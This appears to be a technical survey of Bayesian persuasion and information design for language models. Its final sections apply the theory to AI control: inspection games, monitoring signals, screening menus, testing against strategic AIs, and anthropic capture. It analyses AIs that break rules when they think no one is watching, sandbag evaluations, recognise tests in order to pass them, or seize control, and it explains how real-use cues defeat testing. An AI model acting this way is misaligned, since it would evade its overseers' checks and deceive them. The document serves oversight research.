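With α below 1, an empty message, one that carries no information, helps the prosecutor. If the judge has α = 0.5 and β = 1, he can win a conviction 76 percent of the time with one informative message. The rate is the same for a judge with α = 1 and β = 2 because the ratio of the exponents is the same. But if he sends an empty message first, her belief in guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.40. He can then raise x from 0.65 to 0.81 and win a conviction 87 percent of the time. With α above 1, an empty message would move her away from conviction, and Kobayashi shows that the prosecutor gains nothing by splitting his information across several messages.

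This could matter for language models, since Kawada and Kellis found that models give their prior too little weight when someone proposes an answer. But both theories assume that the receiver forms a belief after each message and uses it as the prior for the next. A language model can reread the whole conversation, and *Same Answer, Different Future* suggests that models reassess the evidence from the text each time they answer. A designer should therefore compare three ways of presenting the same evidence: all in one message, spread over several turns, and spread over several turns with the model stating its belief after each. If only the last changes the result, the model is probably using its stated belief as the new prior.

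Sequences of messages are also harder to optimize. Azrieli and Das point out that different sequences can lead to the same Bayesian posterior but different distorted posteriors, so concavification no longer applies. For a short sequence, the designer can work backward, starting with the best last message for each belief the receiver might hold before receiving it.

### Combining framing with signals

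The designer can also choose the wording. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) develops the framing model that Lin illustrated with a realtor. The framing sets the receiver's prior, which the receiver then updates on the signals by Bayes' rule. In the paper's main example, a clothing brand's slogan is the framing because it is the same for every product, while its discounts are signals because they vary with product quality.

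Framing and signal design work best together. Suppose a framing raises a Bayesian judge's prior from 0.3 to 0.35, while 30 percent of defendants are still guilty. Let x be the probability that an innocent defendant gets a "guilty" signal. If the prosecutor keeps x at 3/7, he gains nothing, because the judge already convicted after every "guilty" signal and still acquits after every "innocent" one. If he raises x to 7/13, the judge convicts 68 percent of defendants instead of 60 percent.

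Dütting and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately best prior for a fixed scheme is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Choosing the framing and the scheme together is easier, because there is an approximation method much faster than exhaustive search.

The sender has to compute the scheme for the prior that the framing actually produces. If the framing in the example raises the judge's prior to 0.34 instead of 0.35, she acquits everyone at x = 7/13. The prosecutor could design for 0.33 instead, which would allow for an error of 0.02 and still convict 64 percent of defendants.

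In their experiments, Dütting and colleagues had a language model propose framings and estimate the prior each would produce in a human receiver. A standard solver then computed the best signals, and the results guided the next round of proposals. When the receiver is itself a language model, the designer can measure its prior under each framing directly. The designer should also refit α and β for each framing, since a framing may change how the model reacts to evidence as well as its prior. The next steps are to compute the best scheme for each framing, with a margin, and test the most promising combinations of framing and scheme on the model.

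## Designing signals when the update rule is unknown or unstable

A designer who has fitted a model's update rule can calculate the best signals for it. But he may be unable to test the model first, its answers may be too erratic for one rule to describe, or the rule may change after he has fitted it. These problems need different remedies. If the rule is fixed but unknown, he will eventually learn it by collecting more data. If it varies from one call to the next, more data will show only how often each variant occurs. If it changes with the prompt or the model version, the old data may no longer describe how the model updates.

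Some evidence suggests that language models change in these ways. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave erratic answers in tests by Shao and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues found that changing the equation in the prompt changed how often their models convicted. Mu and colleagues found different update rules in successive OpenAI models.

### A fixed rule that the designer doesn't know

Suppose the judge follows Grether's rule with α = 1, and the prosecutor knows only that β is somewhere between 0.5 and 2. As before, her prior is 0.3, she convicts at 0.5, and x is the probability that an innocent defendant draws "guilty". These are the conviction rates for four schemes and three possible judges:

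| Scheme | x | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Built for β = 0.5 | 0.18 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Built for β = 1 | 0.43 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Built for β = 2 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The scheme built for β = 0.5 gets 43 percent from every judge in the range. No scheme can guarantee more, because the judge may have β = 0.5, and 43 percent is the most any scheme can get from her. If the judge is more responsive than the prosecutor feared, he gets less than he would have with a scheme built for her, by 17 percentage points if she is Bayesian and 33 if her β is 2.

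A receiver who underreacts is not the worst case for every sender. De Clippel and Zhang describe an employee, Abe, who gathers information for a manager about a new venture. The manager drops the venture if success looks unlikely, gives it to Abe if success looks moderately likely, and gives it to his colleague Bob if the probability of success is above 0.8. Her prior is 0.5. If she is Bayesian, Abe does best with a favorable message that raises her belief to exactly 0.8. If she moves only nine tenths of the way from her prior to the Bayesian posterior, he does best with stronger evidence, which would raise a Bayesian's belief to 0.83.

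If Abe designs his scheme for the cautious manager but faces a Bayesian, her belief moves to 0.83 and she picks Bob. If he designs it for the Bayesian but faces the cautious manager, her belief moves to 0.77 and she still picks Abe. He is therefore safest designing for the most responsive manager, whereas the prosecutor is safest designing for the least responsive judge. De Clippel and Zhang prove that, among update rules with an invertible distortion function, no rule is better for the sender than another in every problem, so a designer has to work out which rule is worst for his own aims.

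### A rule that varies from call to call

Now suppose that β is 1 with probability p and 0.5 otherwise, and that chance decides this anew in every call. The Bayesian scheme produces convictions only in the calls where β is 1, so its average conviction rate is 0.6p. The scheme built for β = 0.5 gets 43 percent whatever happens. The Bayesian scheme is better on average only if

0.6p > 0.3/0.7

which means that p must exceed 5/7, or about 0.71.

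A compromise between the two schemes would not help. De Clippel and Zhang show that a sender who can assign probabilities to the possible rules can still use concavification, as long as each rule systematically distorts the Bayesian posterior. The sender averages his payoff over the rules at each Bayesian posterior, then draws the lowest concave curve over the result. For the prosecutor, the average payoff is 0 below a posterior of 0.5, p from there up to 0.7, and 1 from 0.7 on. At 0.3, the curve's height is the larger of 0.6p and 0.43, so one of the two schemes is always best.

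The same comparison applies to any risky scheme that gives the designer a value of A when it works and nothing when it fails. If a safe scheme always gives B, the risky scheme is better on average only if its probability of working is above B/A. For example, the Bayesian scheme needs to work just over half the time to beat full disclosure. A designer who gets only one attempt may still prefer the safe scheme.

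The designer can also reduce the variation itself if he controls how the model runs. At p = 0.8, the judge convicts on the Bayesian scheme's "guilty" message in 80 percent of runs. A majority vote over five independent runs would convict on that message 94 percent of the time, raising the overall conviction rate from 48 to 57 percent. If p were below 0.5, the vote would lower the conviction rate, because the majority would usually acquit.

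### A rule that changes with the prompt or the version

When the update rule depends on the prompt, the designer's best scheme depends on whether he knows which prompt is in use. Suppose a model reliably convicts at an x of up to 0.40 under one system prompt, 0.35 under another and 0.20 under a third, and the three prompts are equally common. If the designer knows the prompt, he can match x to it and get an average conviction rate of 52 percent. If he doesn't, the highest x that works for all three is 0.20, which gives a rate of 44 percent.

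Neither figure applies to a fourth, untested prompt. If he draws 20 prompts at random from those in use and the scheme works in all of them, he can be 95 percent confident only that it fails in at most 14 percent of prompts. To lower this limit to 1 percent, he would need about 300 prompts without a failure. Twenty paraphrases he wrote himself don't support even the 14 percent limit, because they are not a random sample of what users write.

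A future model version is harder to allow for because the designer can't sample from it yet. The designer can use the differences between past versions to estimate roughly how much the next version will differ, but it may differ by more than any of them did.

### Allowing for errors in belief

Another approach is to assume only that the receiver's posterior is within some distance ε of the Bayesian one, whatever rule produced it. In de Clippel and Zhang's robust version of persuasion, the sender values each Bayesian posterior at the lowest payoff he could get from any belief within ε of it, then applies concavification as usual.

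For the prosecutor, this means aiming for a posterior of 0.5 + ε instead of 0.5. Since all the guilty defendants draw "guilty", the share of defendants who draw it is 0.3/(0.5 + ε):

| Largest error in the judge's belief | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior to aim for | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Guaranteed convictions | 60% | 55% | 50% | 43% | 30% |

At an error of 0.5, full disclosure is the only scheme with a guarantee. If the error could be larger, the judge might acquit even on conclusive proof, so no scheme would have a guarantee.

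This method works well for a language model when tests show small errors, as they do for models that reason about a problem with stated probabilities and a simple formula. The guarantee is weaker when a model answers immediately. In the protein example from Filbry and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B was off by 0.32 without reasoning, and a prosecutor who allowed for errors of that size could guarantee only 36 percent. The method also needs an error bound that holds in every run, because a single answer outside the bound would invalidate the guarantee.

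### Receivers that act almost optimally

Some theories assume that the receiver errs in her action rather than in her belief. In *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, Chen and Lin (2023) assume that the receiver computes the Bayesian posterior but may take any action whose expected utility is within γ of the best, and with a small probability δ may take a worse one. This model also covers small errors in belief, because if utilities run from 0 to 1, a receiver whose posterior is off by at most ε loses at most 2ε by acting on it.

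Their guarantee needs two conditions. Each state must have a single best action for the receiver, and each action must be the single best one in some state. The sender can then find a scheme that costs him, compared with the classical optimum, no more than

γ/(μΔ) + δ

where μ is the probability of the least likely state and Δ is the smallest amount by which the best action beats another in any state. The same expression limits how much he could gain if the receiver's errors all happened to favor him.

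In this scheme, the sender usually follows the classical one, but with some probability he recommends whatever is best for the receiver in the true state. This makes her strictly better off obeying each recommendation. For example, if the judge's belief may be off by 0.05, the prosecutor can tell the truth in 18 percent of cases. That lowers x from 0.43 to 0.35 and raises the posterior after a "guilty" recommendation to 0.55.

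The formula gives a much lower guarantee than the direct calculation. With γ = 0.1, μ = 0.3 and Δ = 1, it allows a loss of 33 percentage points and so guarantees only 27 percent convictions, less than full disclosure gives. The prosecutor's actual guarantee is 55 percent. The theorem shows that small errors have limited consequences in a large class of problems, but a designer should calculate the guarantee for his own problem.

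The allowance for rare large errors makes this approach more realistic for a language model than a strict bound on beliefs, since one bad answer in a hundred lowers the sender's success rate by at most one percentage point. But the conditions for the approach can fail. In one of Chen and Lin's examples, the receiver gains only by taking one action in one of two equally likely states, and the sender gains only if the receiver takes the other action in the other state. A model that screens payments would be in the receiver's position if its instructions rewarded it for blocking fraud but gave no credit for approving honest payments. It would lose nothing by blocking everything. Under the classical assumption that an indifferent receiver takes the action the sender prefers, full disclosure gets every honest payment approved. In the worst case, the model approves none, and no margin in the signals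 can fix that. The designer has to change the instructions so that they also reward approving honest payments.

Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, study how hard it is to compute the best scheme for a receiver who only approximately best responds. They point out that the sender can make errors too. Suppose a seller's scheme calls for labeling a bad apple "probably good" with probability 0.499. If a faulty randomizing device does so with probability 0.501, the buyer stops buying. A designer who has a language model draw the messages should therefore check how often it sends each one.

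Yang and Zhang also show that recommending actions can get the sender only half as much as a richer set of messages would, even with two actions and three states. An efficient algorithm finds the exact optimum when there are few states or few actions. No such algorithm exists for the general problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Most decisions a designer would give a model, such as approve or reject, have few actions, so computing the optimum should rarely be the obstacle.

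### Random choice

A language model samples its text, so the same belief can lead to different actions. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2023) analyzes a receiver who has correct Bayesian beliefs but chooses between two actions by quantal response, meaning that she is more likely to take the better action but not certain to. Applied to the judge, this gives the formula that Mu and colleagues use for noisy verdicts, with 1/σ replaced by λ, which measures how rational she is. At λ = 0 she chooses each verdict with equal probability, and as λ grows her behavior approaches that of the classical judge.

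If the sender's payoff depends only on the action, one of the schemes that are optimal for a fully rational receiver gets him at least half of what he could achieve if he knew λ. The prosecutor example shows where the factor of two comes from. Under the prosecutor's Bayesian scheme, a noisy judge convicts on only half of the "guilty" messages, so 30 percent of cases end in conviction. If the noise is slight, the prosecutor could get close to 60 percent by reducing x a little. At λ = 20, the best x is about 0.31, and 50 percent of cases end in conviction.

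With more than two states, the choice of messages for the unfavorable states matters too. A fully rational receiver behaves the same way whether the sender combines those states into one message or reveals each separately. For a noisy receiver, Feng and colleagues prove that revealing them separately secures the guarantee, and that combining them can leave the sender with an arbitrarily small fraction of the best payoff. This is because the sender gains from spreading out the receiver's beliefs wherever his payoff is convex in them, as the judge's probability of convicting is when her belief is below 0.5.

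The guarantee disappears if the sender also cares about the state. Feng and colleagues prove that no scheme can then guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff for every λ, even with only two states. This is a serious limit because a designer who wants a model to approve safe requests and reject dangerous ones cares about the state, and so would need at least a rough estimate of λ. Quantal response assumes that the beliefs themselves are correct, so it fits sampling noise better than it fits a language model's other errors. A designer can test it by checking whether the measured conviction rates follow the formula as x changes.

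### Unknown preferences

The receiver may also value her options differently than the sender expects. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, suppose that the sender knows each of her utilities only to within a small interval. They prove that in almost all problems, his guaranteed payoff approaches the classical one as the intervals shrink, though he may have to change the scheme to achieve this. If the judge's threshold is between 0.48 and 0.52, the prosecutor has to design for 0.52, and he still gets a conviction 58 percent of the time.

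In one exception, a job candidate is qualified with probability 0.5. A recruiter can reject her (worth 0 to her), offer a short contract (worth 0.1) or offer a long one (worth 1). If she is qualified, he is almost exactly indifferent between the two contracts. If he slightly prefers the long one, full disclosure gives her an expected payoff of 0.5. If he slightly prefers the short one, he never offers the long contract, and she gets less than 0.1 whatever she does.

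The example also shows that the scheme with the best guarantee can be a poor choice. The candidate maximizes her worst case by blurring the evidence so that she gets a short contract two thirds of the time, which is worth 0.067. Full disclosure guarantees only 0.05, but it gives her 0.5 if the recruiter does prefer the long contract. By blurring, she gives up a likely gain of 0.433 to raise her guarantee by 0.017. She could instead minimize regret, the most she could lose compared with the best scheme for the recruiter she actually meets. By that standard, full disclosure is far better than the blurred scheme.

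The theorem is about extremely small uncertainty, so it applies when the designer has already measured closely how the model weighs wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals. It gives no guarantee if a new system prompt tells the model that wrongful convictions are ten times worse.

### Learning the rule from the receiver's responses

A sender who meets the same receiver many times can start with a safe scheme and adjust it. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, consider one who moves a fixed fraction w of the way from her prior to the Bayesian posterior. The sender doesn't know w, and he sees only her actions. For the prosecutor's judge, the Bayesian posterior needed for a conviction is

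0.3 + 0.2/w

This is 0.5 when w is 1 and 0.7 when w is 0.5. If w is below 2/7, she acquits even when the proof of guilt is conclusive.

Evidence that is too weak hurts the prosecutor far more than evidence that is stronger than necessary. Binary search would find w quickly by testing the middle of the remaining range each time, but it doesn't account for this difference. Pan and colleagues therefore start with the strongest evidence in the range and move toward weaker evidence in steps. After an acquittal, or when it reaches the end of the range, the algorithm keeps the interval it has just narrowed down and squares the step size.

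Suppose the judge's true w is 0.5. In the first two tests, at w = 0.79 and 0.54, she acquits because the evidence is too weak. With a step of 1/16, the prosecutor then tests 0.35, 0.41 and 0.47, and she convicts each time. The schemes in these three tests have conviction rates of 34, 38 and 42 percent, compared with 43 percent for the best scheme. She acquits in the next test, at 0.54, so he knows w is between 0.47 and 0.54 and continues with steps of 1/256.

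Pan and colleagues measure an algorithm's regret, the total payoff that the sender loses over T rounds compared with someone who knew w from the start. Their algorithm has regret of order log log T, compared with log T for binary search, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in general. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles log T but raises log log T by only about a third. Each bound also includes a constant that depends on the problem, so a designer can't calculate from these rates alone how many convictions he will lose.

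*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies an unknown prior instead of an unknown update rule. The receiver is Bayesian, but she knows that the sender is learning from her, and she may act against her immediate interest to get better information later. For example, the judge might acquit despite evidence adequate to convict, so that the prosecutor will offer stronger evidence next time.

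Their algorithm delays its response to the receiver's actions so that she gains little by misleading the sender. It records her action the first time a test message appears, then waits m more rounds before changing the scheme, and ignores what she does in the meantime. If she values each round at d times the one before, with d below 1, misleading the sender gains her at most d^(m+1)/(1 − d). When her maximum payoff per round is 1 and d = 0.9, a wait of 50 rounds reduces this bound to 0.05. At d = 0.99, the same reduction takes about 760 rounds. The sender's regret is of order log² T. If the receiver is perfectly patient, so that d = 1, Li and Lin prove that no algorithm can prevent his regret from growing in proportion to T.

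### Whether a language model is stable enough to learn

These guarantees are theorems about idealized receivers. Pan and colleagues assume that w stays the same in every round, that the receiver never overreacts, and that her action follows from her belief without noise. They allow the prior and payoffs to change between rounds if the sender knows them. They list noisy feedback as an open problem, and sampling makes a language model's feedback noisy.

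A single random answer can do lasting damage. In the example, suppose the judge convicts by chance in the test at 0.54, although the evidence is too weak for her. The algorithm sets 0.54 as a lower bound on w and never revises it. It then settles on evidence that leaves her at 0.49 or below, so she usually acquits from then on. A chance acquittal in the test at 0.41 would do less harm, because the prosecutor would only end up using stronger evidence than necessary. The designer should therefore repeat each test before moving to weaker evidence. If a single run gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time, the majority of five runs is wrong about once in 900 tests. The judge's answers approach a coin flip near her switching point, so the designer should stop weakening the evidence slightly before reaching it.

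An update to the model breaks the assumption, because the new version's w may lie outside the interval the algorithm has found. The algorithm doesn't test for changes after it settles on a scheme, so the designer has to add a test. If the model has been convicting on 95 percent of "guilty" messages, three acquittals in a row on such messages would have a probability of about 1 in 8,000 if nothing had changed, which justifies going back to the safe end. Frequent updates also leave fewer rounds to make up for the payoff lost while learning. With only a few dozen decisions per version, the fixed scheme for the worst plausible rule may well be the better choice.

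Resets between conversations mostly help the designer. Because the model keeps no record of earlier tests, the designer can repeat a test under the same conditions, and the model can't use past tests to plan a deception. But the results apply to fresh conversations. If all the rounds take place in one long conversation, the earlier verdicts become part of the prompt and may change how the model answers.

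A model that can recognize an experiment may behave differently in it than in ordinary use. Learning from real decisions reduces this problem because there is no separate test to recognize, but it doesn't help if the model works out that its answers will shape later messages and cares about the result. Such a model resembles Li and Lin's strategic receiver, and if it gives future conversations as much weight as the present one, no delay is long enough to remove its incentive to influence those messages. A model that doesn't remember other conversations could still do this by following the same policy in each one. A designer can test for this behavior by telling the model in some conversations that its answers will determine future messages, then comparing its decisions with those in conversations that don't mention this.

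### Choosing and maintaining a scheme

A designer can put these results to use in the following order:

1. **Test full disclosure.** State the scheme in the prompt, send conclusive evidence, and count how often the model acts on it. If it often fails to, abandon the scheme, because a designer can't rely on weaker evidence to move a model that ignores proof. A program that does the updating and makes the decision is then a better option.
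2. **Measure the switching point in the conditions of use.** Vary x under a random sample of real prompts, with several runs for each. Keep the differences between runs separate from the differences between prompts, since a majority vote can reduce only the former.
3. **Optimize if the switching point is stable.** This requires that it differs between prompts by no more than the measurement error, and that the designer will notice a change of version. He should still leave a margin for that error, as the exact optimum has none.
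4. **Add a larger margin if the switching point varies within a known range.** Design for the worst case in that range, after working out which end is worst for the sender's own aims. If failures are cheap and their frequency is known, compare this scheme with a riskier one by the ratio B/A.
5. **Disclose fully if the margin uses up most of the gain.** The prosecutor's advantage over full disclosure is 30 points with an exact scheme and 13 when β may be as low as 0.5. With an error of 0.4 in the judge's belief, it is only 3 points, which may not pay for the testing. Full disclosure also makes sense when the designer can't put any limit on how the rule varies but the model does act on proof.
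6. **Abandon the scheme if one failure would be unacceptable or the model may be gaming the tests.** A conviction rate averaged over many runs is no help in the first case, and in the second the measurements may not describe what the model will do.

The designer should repeat the measurements whenever the model version, system prompt, message template, reasoning setting or token limit changes, and before using the scheme on a new kind of case. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so the designer should also run a small fixed set of test cases at regular intervals. The set should include values of x just above and just below the switching point, because a small shift in the rule will show up there first.

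## Whether schemes that control an AI through its information hold up

The prosecutor wants convictions, but a designer may have a better reason to influence a model, such as keeping it from doing harm. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) proposes Bayesian persuasion for this purpose, along with mechanism design and contract theory, the branches of economics that cover screening. A model's errors in updating damage some of these schemes much more than others, depending on who has to update:

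| Scheme | Who updates | What the designer has to know about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The AI, after a message from a scheme fixed in advance | Its prior, its update rule and the probability at which it changes its action |
| Signaling, with the AI as receiver | The AI, after a costly action by the designer | The same, and how it interprets actions it never expected to see |
| Screening | The designer, after the AI chooses from a menu | What the AI prefers, and whether its preferences are stable |

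### An inspection game

Suppose an AI can follow a rule or break it. Breaking the rule gains it 1 if nobody is watching and costs it 4 if somebody is, while following it is worth 0. If the AI gives a probability of p to somebody watching, breaking the rule is worth

(1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p

so the AI complies when p is at least 0.2.

Suppose the AI starts with a 0.25 probability that somebody is watching. It then notices a cue, such as a missing log file, that is 0.8 times as likely when somebody is watching as when nobody is. If it updates by Bayes' rule, the probability falls to 0.21 and it complies. If the cue appears in two places and the AI counts it twice, the probability falls to 0.18 and it breaks the rule.

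A larger penalty would make the scheme safer. If the penalty for breaking the rule while somebody was watching were 9, the AI would comply at any probability of being watched from 0.1 up, even if it counted the cue four times. But the AI has to care about the penalty and believe that the penalty will follow.

### Persuading an AI that somebody may be watching

Suppose the designer can watch only 10 percent of runs, and the penalty is 4 again. An AI that knows only this rate always breaks the rule. If the designer truthfully tells it which runs he is watching, it complies in those 10 percent.

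Persuasion does better in theory, and it doesn't require the designer to lie. He announces a scheme that sends the message "this run may be inspected" in every run he watches and in four out of nine of the others. The message then goes out in half of all runs, and he is watching a fifth of those. A Bayesian AI that gets the message therefore puts the probability of being watched at exactly 0.2, which is enough for it to comply. Compliance rises from 10 to 50 percent.

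Like the prosecutor's best scheme, this one has no margin for error. An AI that underreacts slightly, with an exponent of 0.9 on the likelihood ratio, reaches a probability of only 0.19 and breaks the rule in every run, so the designer would have done better to tell it which runs he was watching.

### Signals that nobody should send

In signaling, the AI learns from the designer's costly actions. Suppose a developer wants its AI to believe that its monitoring works, and gains 10 if the AI complies. Each independent audit costs 1 if the monitoring works and 3 if the developer is bluffing and has to fake the evidence. If the AI complies only after four audits, a bluffing developer would have to pay 12 to gain 10, so it publishes none. A developer with working monitoring pays only 4, so it publishes all four, and the AI can tell from the audits whether the monitoring works.

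But the AI can't use Bayes' rule to decide what three audits mean. Neither kind of developer publishes three in this equilibrium, so the probability of seeing three is zero for both, and the calculation would divide zero by zero. Economists fill this gap by assuming what the observer would believe. In Spence's model, for example, the employer takes any education below the threshold as a sign of low productivity.

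A language model will answer anyway, perhaps based on how its training text discusses audits. If it treats three audits as nearly four and complies, a bluffing developer can pay 9 to gain 10. Bluffers will then publish three audits, and doing so will no longer distinguish them from other developers. A designer who relies on signaling therefore has to test the receiver both on the actions the theory expects and on those it predicts the receiver will never see.

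### When the AI chooses and the designer updates

Screening reverses the roles, so the designer offers a choice of contracts and the AI picks one. Suppose one contract gives broad access to tools, and the other gives narrow access and less interruption. An AI that wants access values the broad contract at 2 if somebody is watching and 5 if nobody is, and the narrow one at 1 either way. It picks the broad contract whether or not it believes it is being watched, so errors in updating can't affect its choice. If the broad contract were worth 0 with somebody watching, the AI would pick it only when it put the probability of being watched below 0.8.

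Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, develop a general theory of such menus for AI systems whose preferences and abilities the designer doesn't know. They interpret the AI's "report" broadly. Its score on an evaluation can count as a choice from the menu if the score determines what the AI may do afterwards. An AI can hide an ability by underperforming, but it can't fake one it lacks. The scheme has to give the AI a reason to report honestly and then obey, even when it could combine a false report with later disobedience.

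The theory allows the AI and the designer to have different priors about the state of the world, provided the AI doesn't rule out any state the designer thinks possible. But if the AI gets new information after its report, it has to update before it acts.

Rewards can make this step much less sensitive to errors in the AI's beliefs than persuasion is. Suppose an AI reviews changes to a program. It gains 1 by approving a safe change, nothing by approving a dangerous one, and r by blocking either, so it approves when its probability that the change is safe is above r. If a Bayesian would assign safety a probability of 0.9 after a clean scan and 0.3 after an alarm, any r between those numbers produces the right action in both cases. With r at 0.6, the AI's probability can be wrong by almost 0.3 in either direction without changing what it does.

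No such margin exists if the AI's preferences are bad enough. Suppose it gains 3 by approving a dangerous change. Approving is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 after a clean scan and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 after an alarm. To stop the AI from approving after an alarm, r must be at least 2.4, but then the AI also blocks after a clean scan. Bergemann and colleagues prove more generally that a reward based only on the action can support a policy if swapping the prescribed actions around any cycle of signals never gives the AI a net gain. Here the swap gains it 2.4 after an alarm and loses it 1.2 after a clean scan, a net gain of 1.2, so the condition fails. A designer who can find out later which changes were dangerous could still succeed by making the reward depend on that.

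Screening can also fail when the designer wants to restrict the AIs that are able to hide their ability. In one of the paper's examples, an AI's ability and bias vary together. If more capable AIs are less biased, the designer does as well as if he knew each AI's ability and bias, because he can give more freedom to AIs that pass harder tests, which incapable, biased AIs can't pass. If more capable AIs are more biased, he wants to give them less freedom, so they underperform to avoid the restrictions. His best option is then to offer every AI the same permissions.

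All of this assumes that the AI's preferences are stable. Bergemann and colleagues treat an AI's preferences as a summary of coherent choices, and note that in most settings they depend on its instructions. If a new system prompt changes what the AI prefers, the designer can infer little about its next action from its earlier menu choice. The persona effects that Zhou and colleagues measured suggest that this is a real risk for small models.

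A designer can also limit how much depends on the AI's goals. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers an AI that reports how a new piece of data predicts an outcome, such as whether a patient needs a heart procedure. The designer doesn't know whether the AI wants to help or hurt. A hostile AI has to keep its report plausible to avoid detection, and the designer limits the damage by choosing what information to use and how much discretion to give the AI. When the AI sends the information, as in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), the result is determined by how the person receiving it updates their beliefs.

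### Tests that look like real work

A safety test is a form of screening in which the designer decides from the AI's behavior whether to deploy it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests, starting with a 50 percent probability that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant would insert a security flaw in 1 percent of tasks at random, it would pass every test with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would be nearly conclusive evidence of alignment. But an assistant that recognizes every test will pass whatever its goals, so the likelihood ratio of a clean record is 1 and the company should stay at 50 percent. The designer can therefore update wrongly by using the likelihoods for a careless AI when facing a strategic one.

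Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study what happens if the AI can't tell a test from real work and doesn't remember earlier tests. A misaligned AI gets R if it behaves badly once deployed, −1 if it has to behave well, and 0 if the designer never deploys it. He deploys it only if it behaves well in all N tests. Because every task looks the same, the AI can only choose one probability p of behaving well. Its expected payoff is

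p^N × [R(1 − p) − p]

which is highest at p = [N/(N + 1)] × [R/(R + 1)]. With R = 1 and one test, p is 0.25, so the AI passes a quarter of the time. With five tests, p rises to 0.42, but the AI passes all five only 1.3 percent of the time. More tests make it behave better in each one and still make it more likely to fail.

This kind of screening can work even if the AI updates its beliefs poorly. Chen and colleagues prove that it still works when the AI gets noisy cues about whether a task is real, as long as every cue also appears in tests. A misaligned AI must sometimes behave badly after at least one of these cues, because otherwise deployment would be worthless to it. With enough tests, the designer will see how it behaves after that cue. Misreading the cue doesn't help the AI avoid detection, because it will misread the cue in tests too.

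A cue that appears only in real use defeats the scheme, however badly the AI updates on other things. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that testing in simulated environments generally depends on the AI being unable to tell them apart from real use. Rare cues are also a problem, because a cue that appears in one test in a thousand has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 tests.

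### Anthropic capture

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) extends the same uncertainty to whether the AI's whole world is real. Under "anthropic capture", an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave in ways that its simulators will reward. The simulators would be the inspectors in the inspection game. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) compares anthropic capture to making the AI believe in an off-switch that it can't stop anyone from pressing.

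If developers simulate 99 AIs for every one they deploy, an AI with no other evidence about its situation might assign a probability of 0.99 to being simulated. Casper suggests that a developer could encourage this reasoning by telling an AI that its predecessors were simulated before they were released.

Whether the belief restrains the AI depends on its goals. Suppose complying is worth 1 to it, and seizing control is worth a million in reality but nothing in a simulation, where its makers would switch it off. It will comply only if it thinks the chance that it is in reality is below one in a million. Casper, following Bostrom, calls such a goal insatiable. If instead the AI's utility has a maximum, and complying gives it 90 percent of that maximum, it complies unless it is more than 90 percent sure that it is in reality.

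Bayes' rule alone doesn't settle what an AI should believe about its own situation. Suppose a developer makes a single random draw that gives a 0.1 probability of running three copies of an AI and watching all of them, and otherwise runs one copy without watching it. Each copy knows this but not which case it is in. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to possibilities that contain more copies, so the odds that a copy is being watched are 0.3 to 0.9, a probability of 0.25. The self-sampling assumption doesn't add this weight, so the probability stays at 0.1.

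With the original payoffs, an AI at 0.25 complies. One at 0.1 breaks the rule if it considers only its own action, because it expects to gain 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. But if it reasons that its copies will do whatever it does, and counts their losses as its own, breaking the rule is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 × 4 = −0.3, so it complies, as it would have planned to before the draw. Chen and colleagues cite proofs that each assumption can agree with the best advance plan if it is paired with the right way of evaluating choices. A designer who relies on an AI's uncertainty about its situation therefore needs to know both what the AI believes and how it chooses.

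Casper also warns that the belief may fade if no simulator ever intervenes. Suppose an AI starts out 99 percent sure it is in a simulation and thinks any simulators would have a 5 percent chance of revealing themselves each day. Each day without a revelation multiplies its odds by 0.95, so after 117 days its probability is below 20 percent. The scheme fails in this case because the AI updates accurately. An AI that starts over in every conversation wouldn't accumulate this evidence unless its prompt or training supplied it.

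*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* (If Anyone Builds It) rejects this idea for highly capable systems. It argues that reality, unlike a training environment, is large and detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist. A superintelligent AI could also make an unusual trade on the stock market and watch a billion human-level trades respond, which would be very hard to fake. Even if the AI suspected it was in a simulation, it would have no particular reason to think the simulators cared how it treated people.

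The argument from detail is strong against simulations of a whole world but much weaker against simulations of a single task. A tester could copy almost everything in a request to fix a function in a program, for example. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) similarly assumes only that a simulation resembles the AI's usual environment closely enough, and acknowledges that this assumption may not hold.

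The simulators' motives matter even if the simulation is perfect. Suppose an AI is 90 percent sure that it is in a simulation, but thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the simulators would punish it for breaking the rule. The probability of punishment is then 0.18. Suppose also that the AI loses 1 if it is punished. If it gains 1 whenever it isn't punished, breaking the rule is worth 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, so it breaks the rule. If it gains 1 only in the real world, breaking the rule is worth 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, so it complies.

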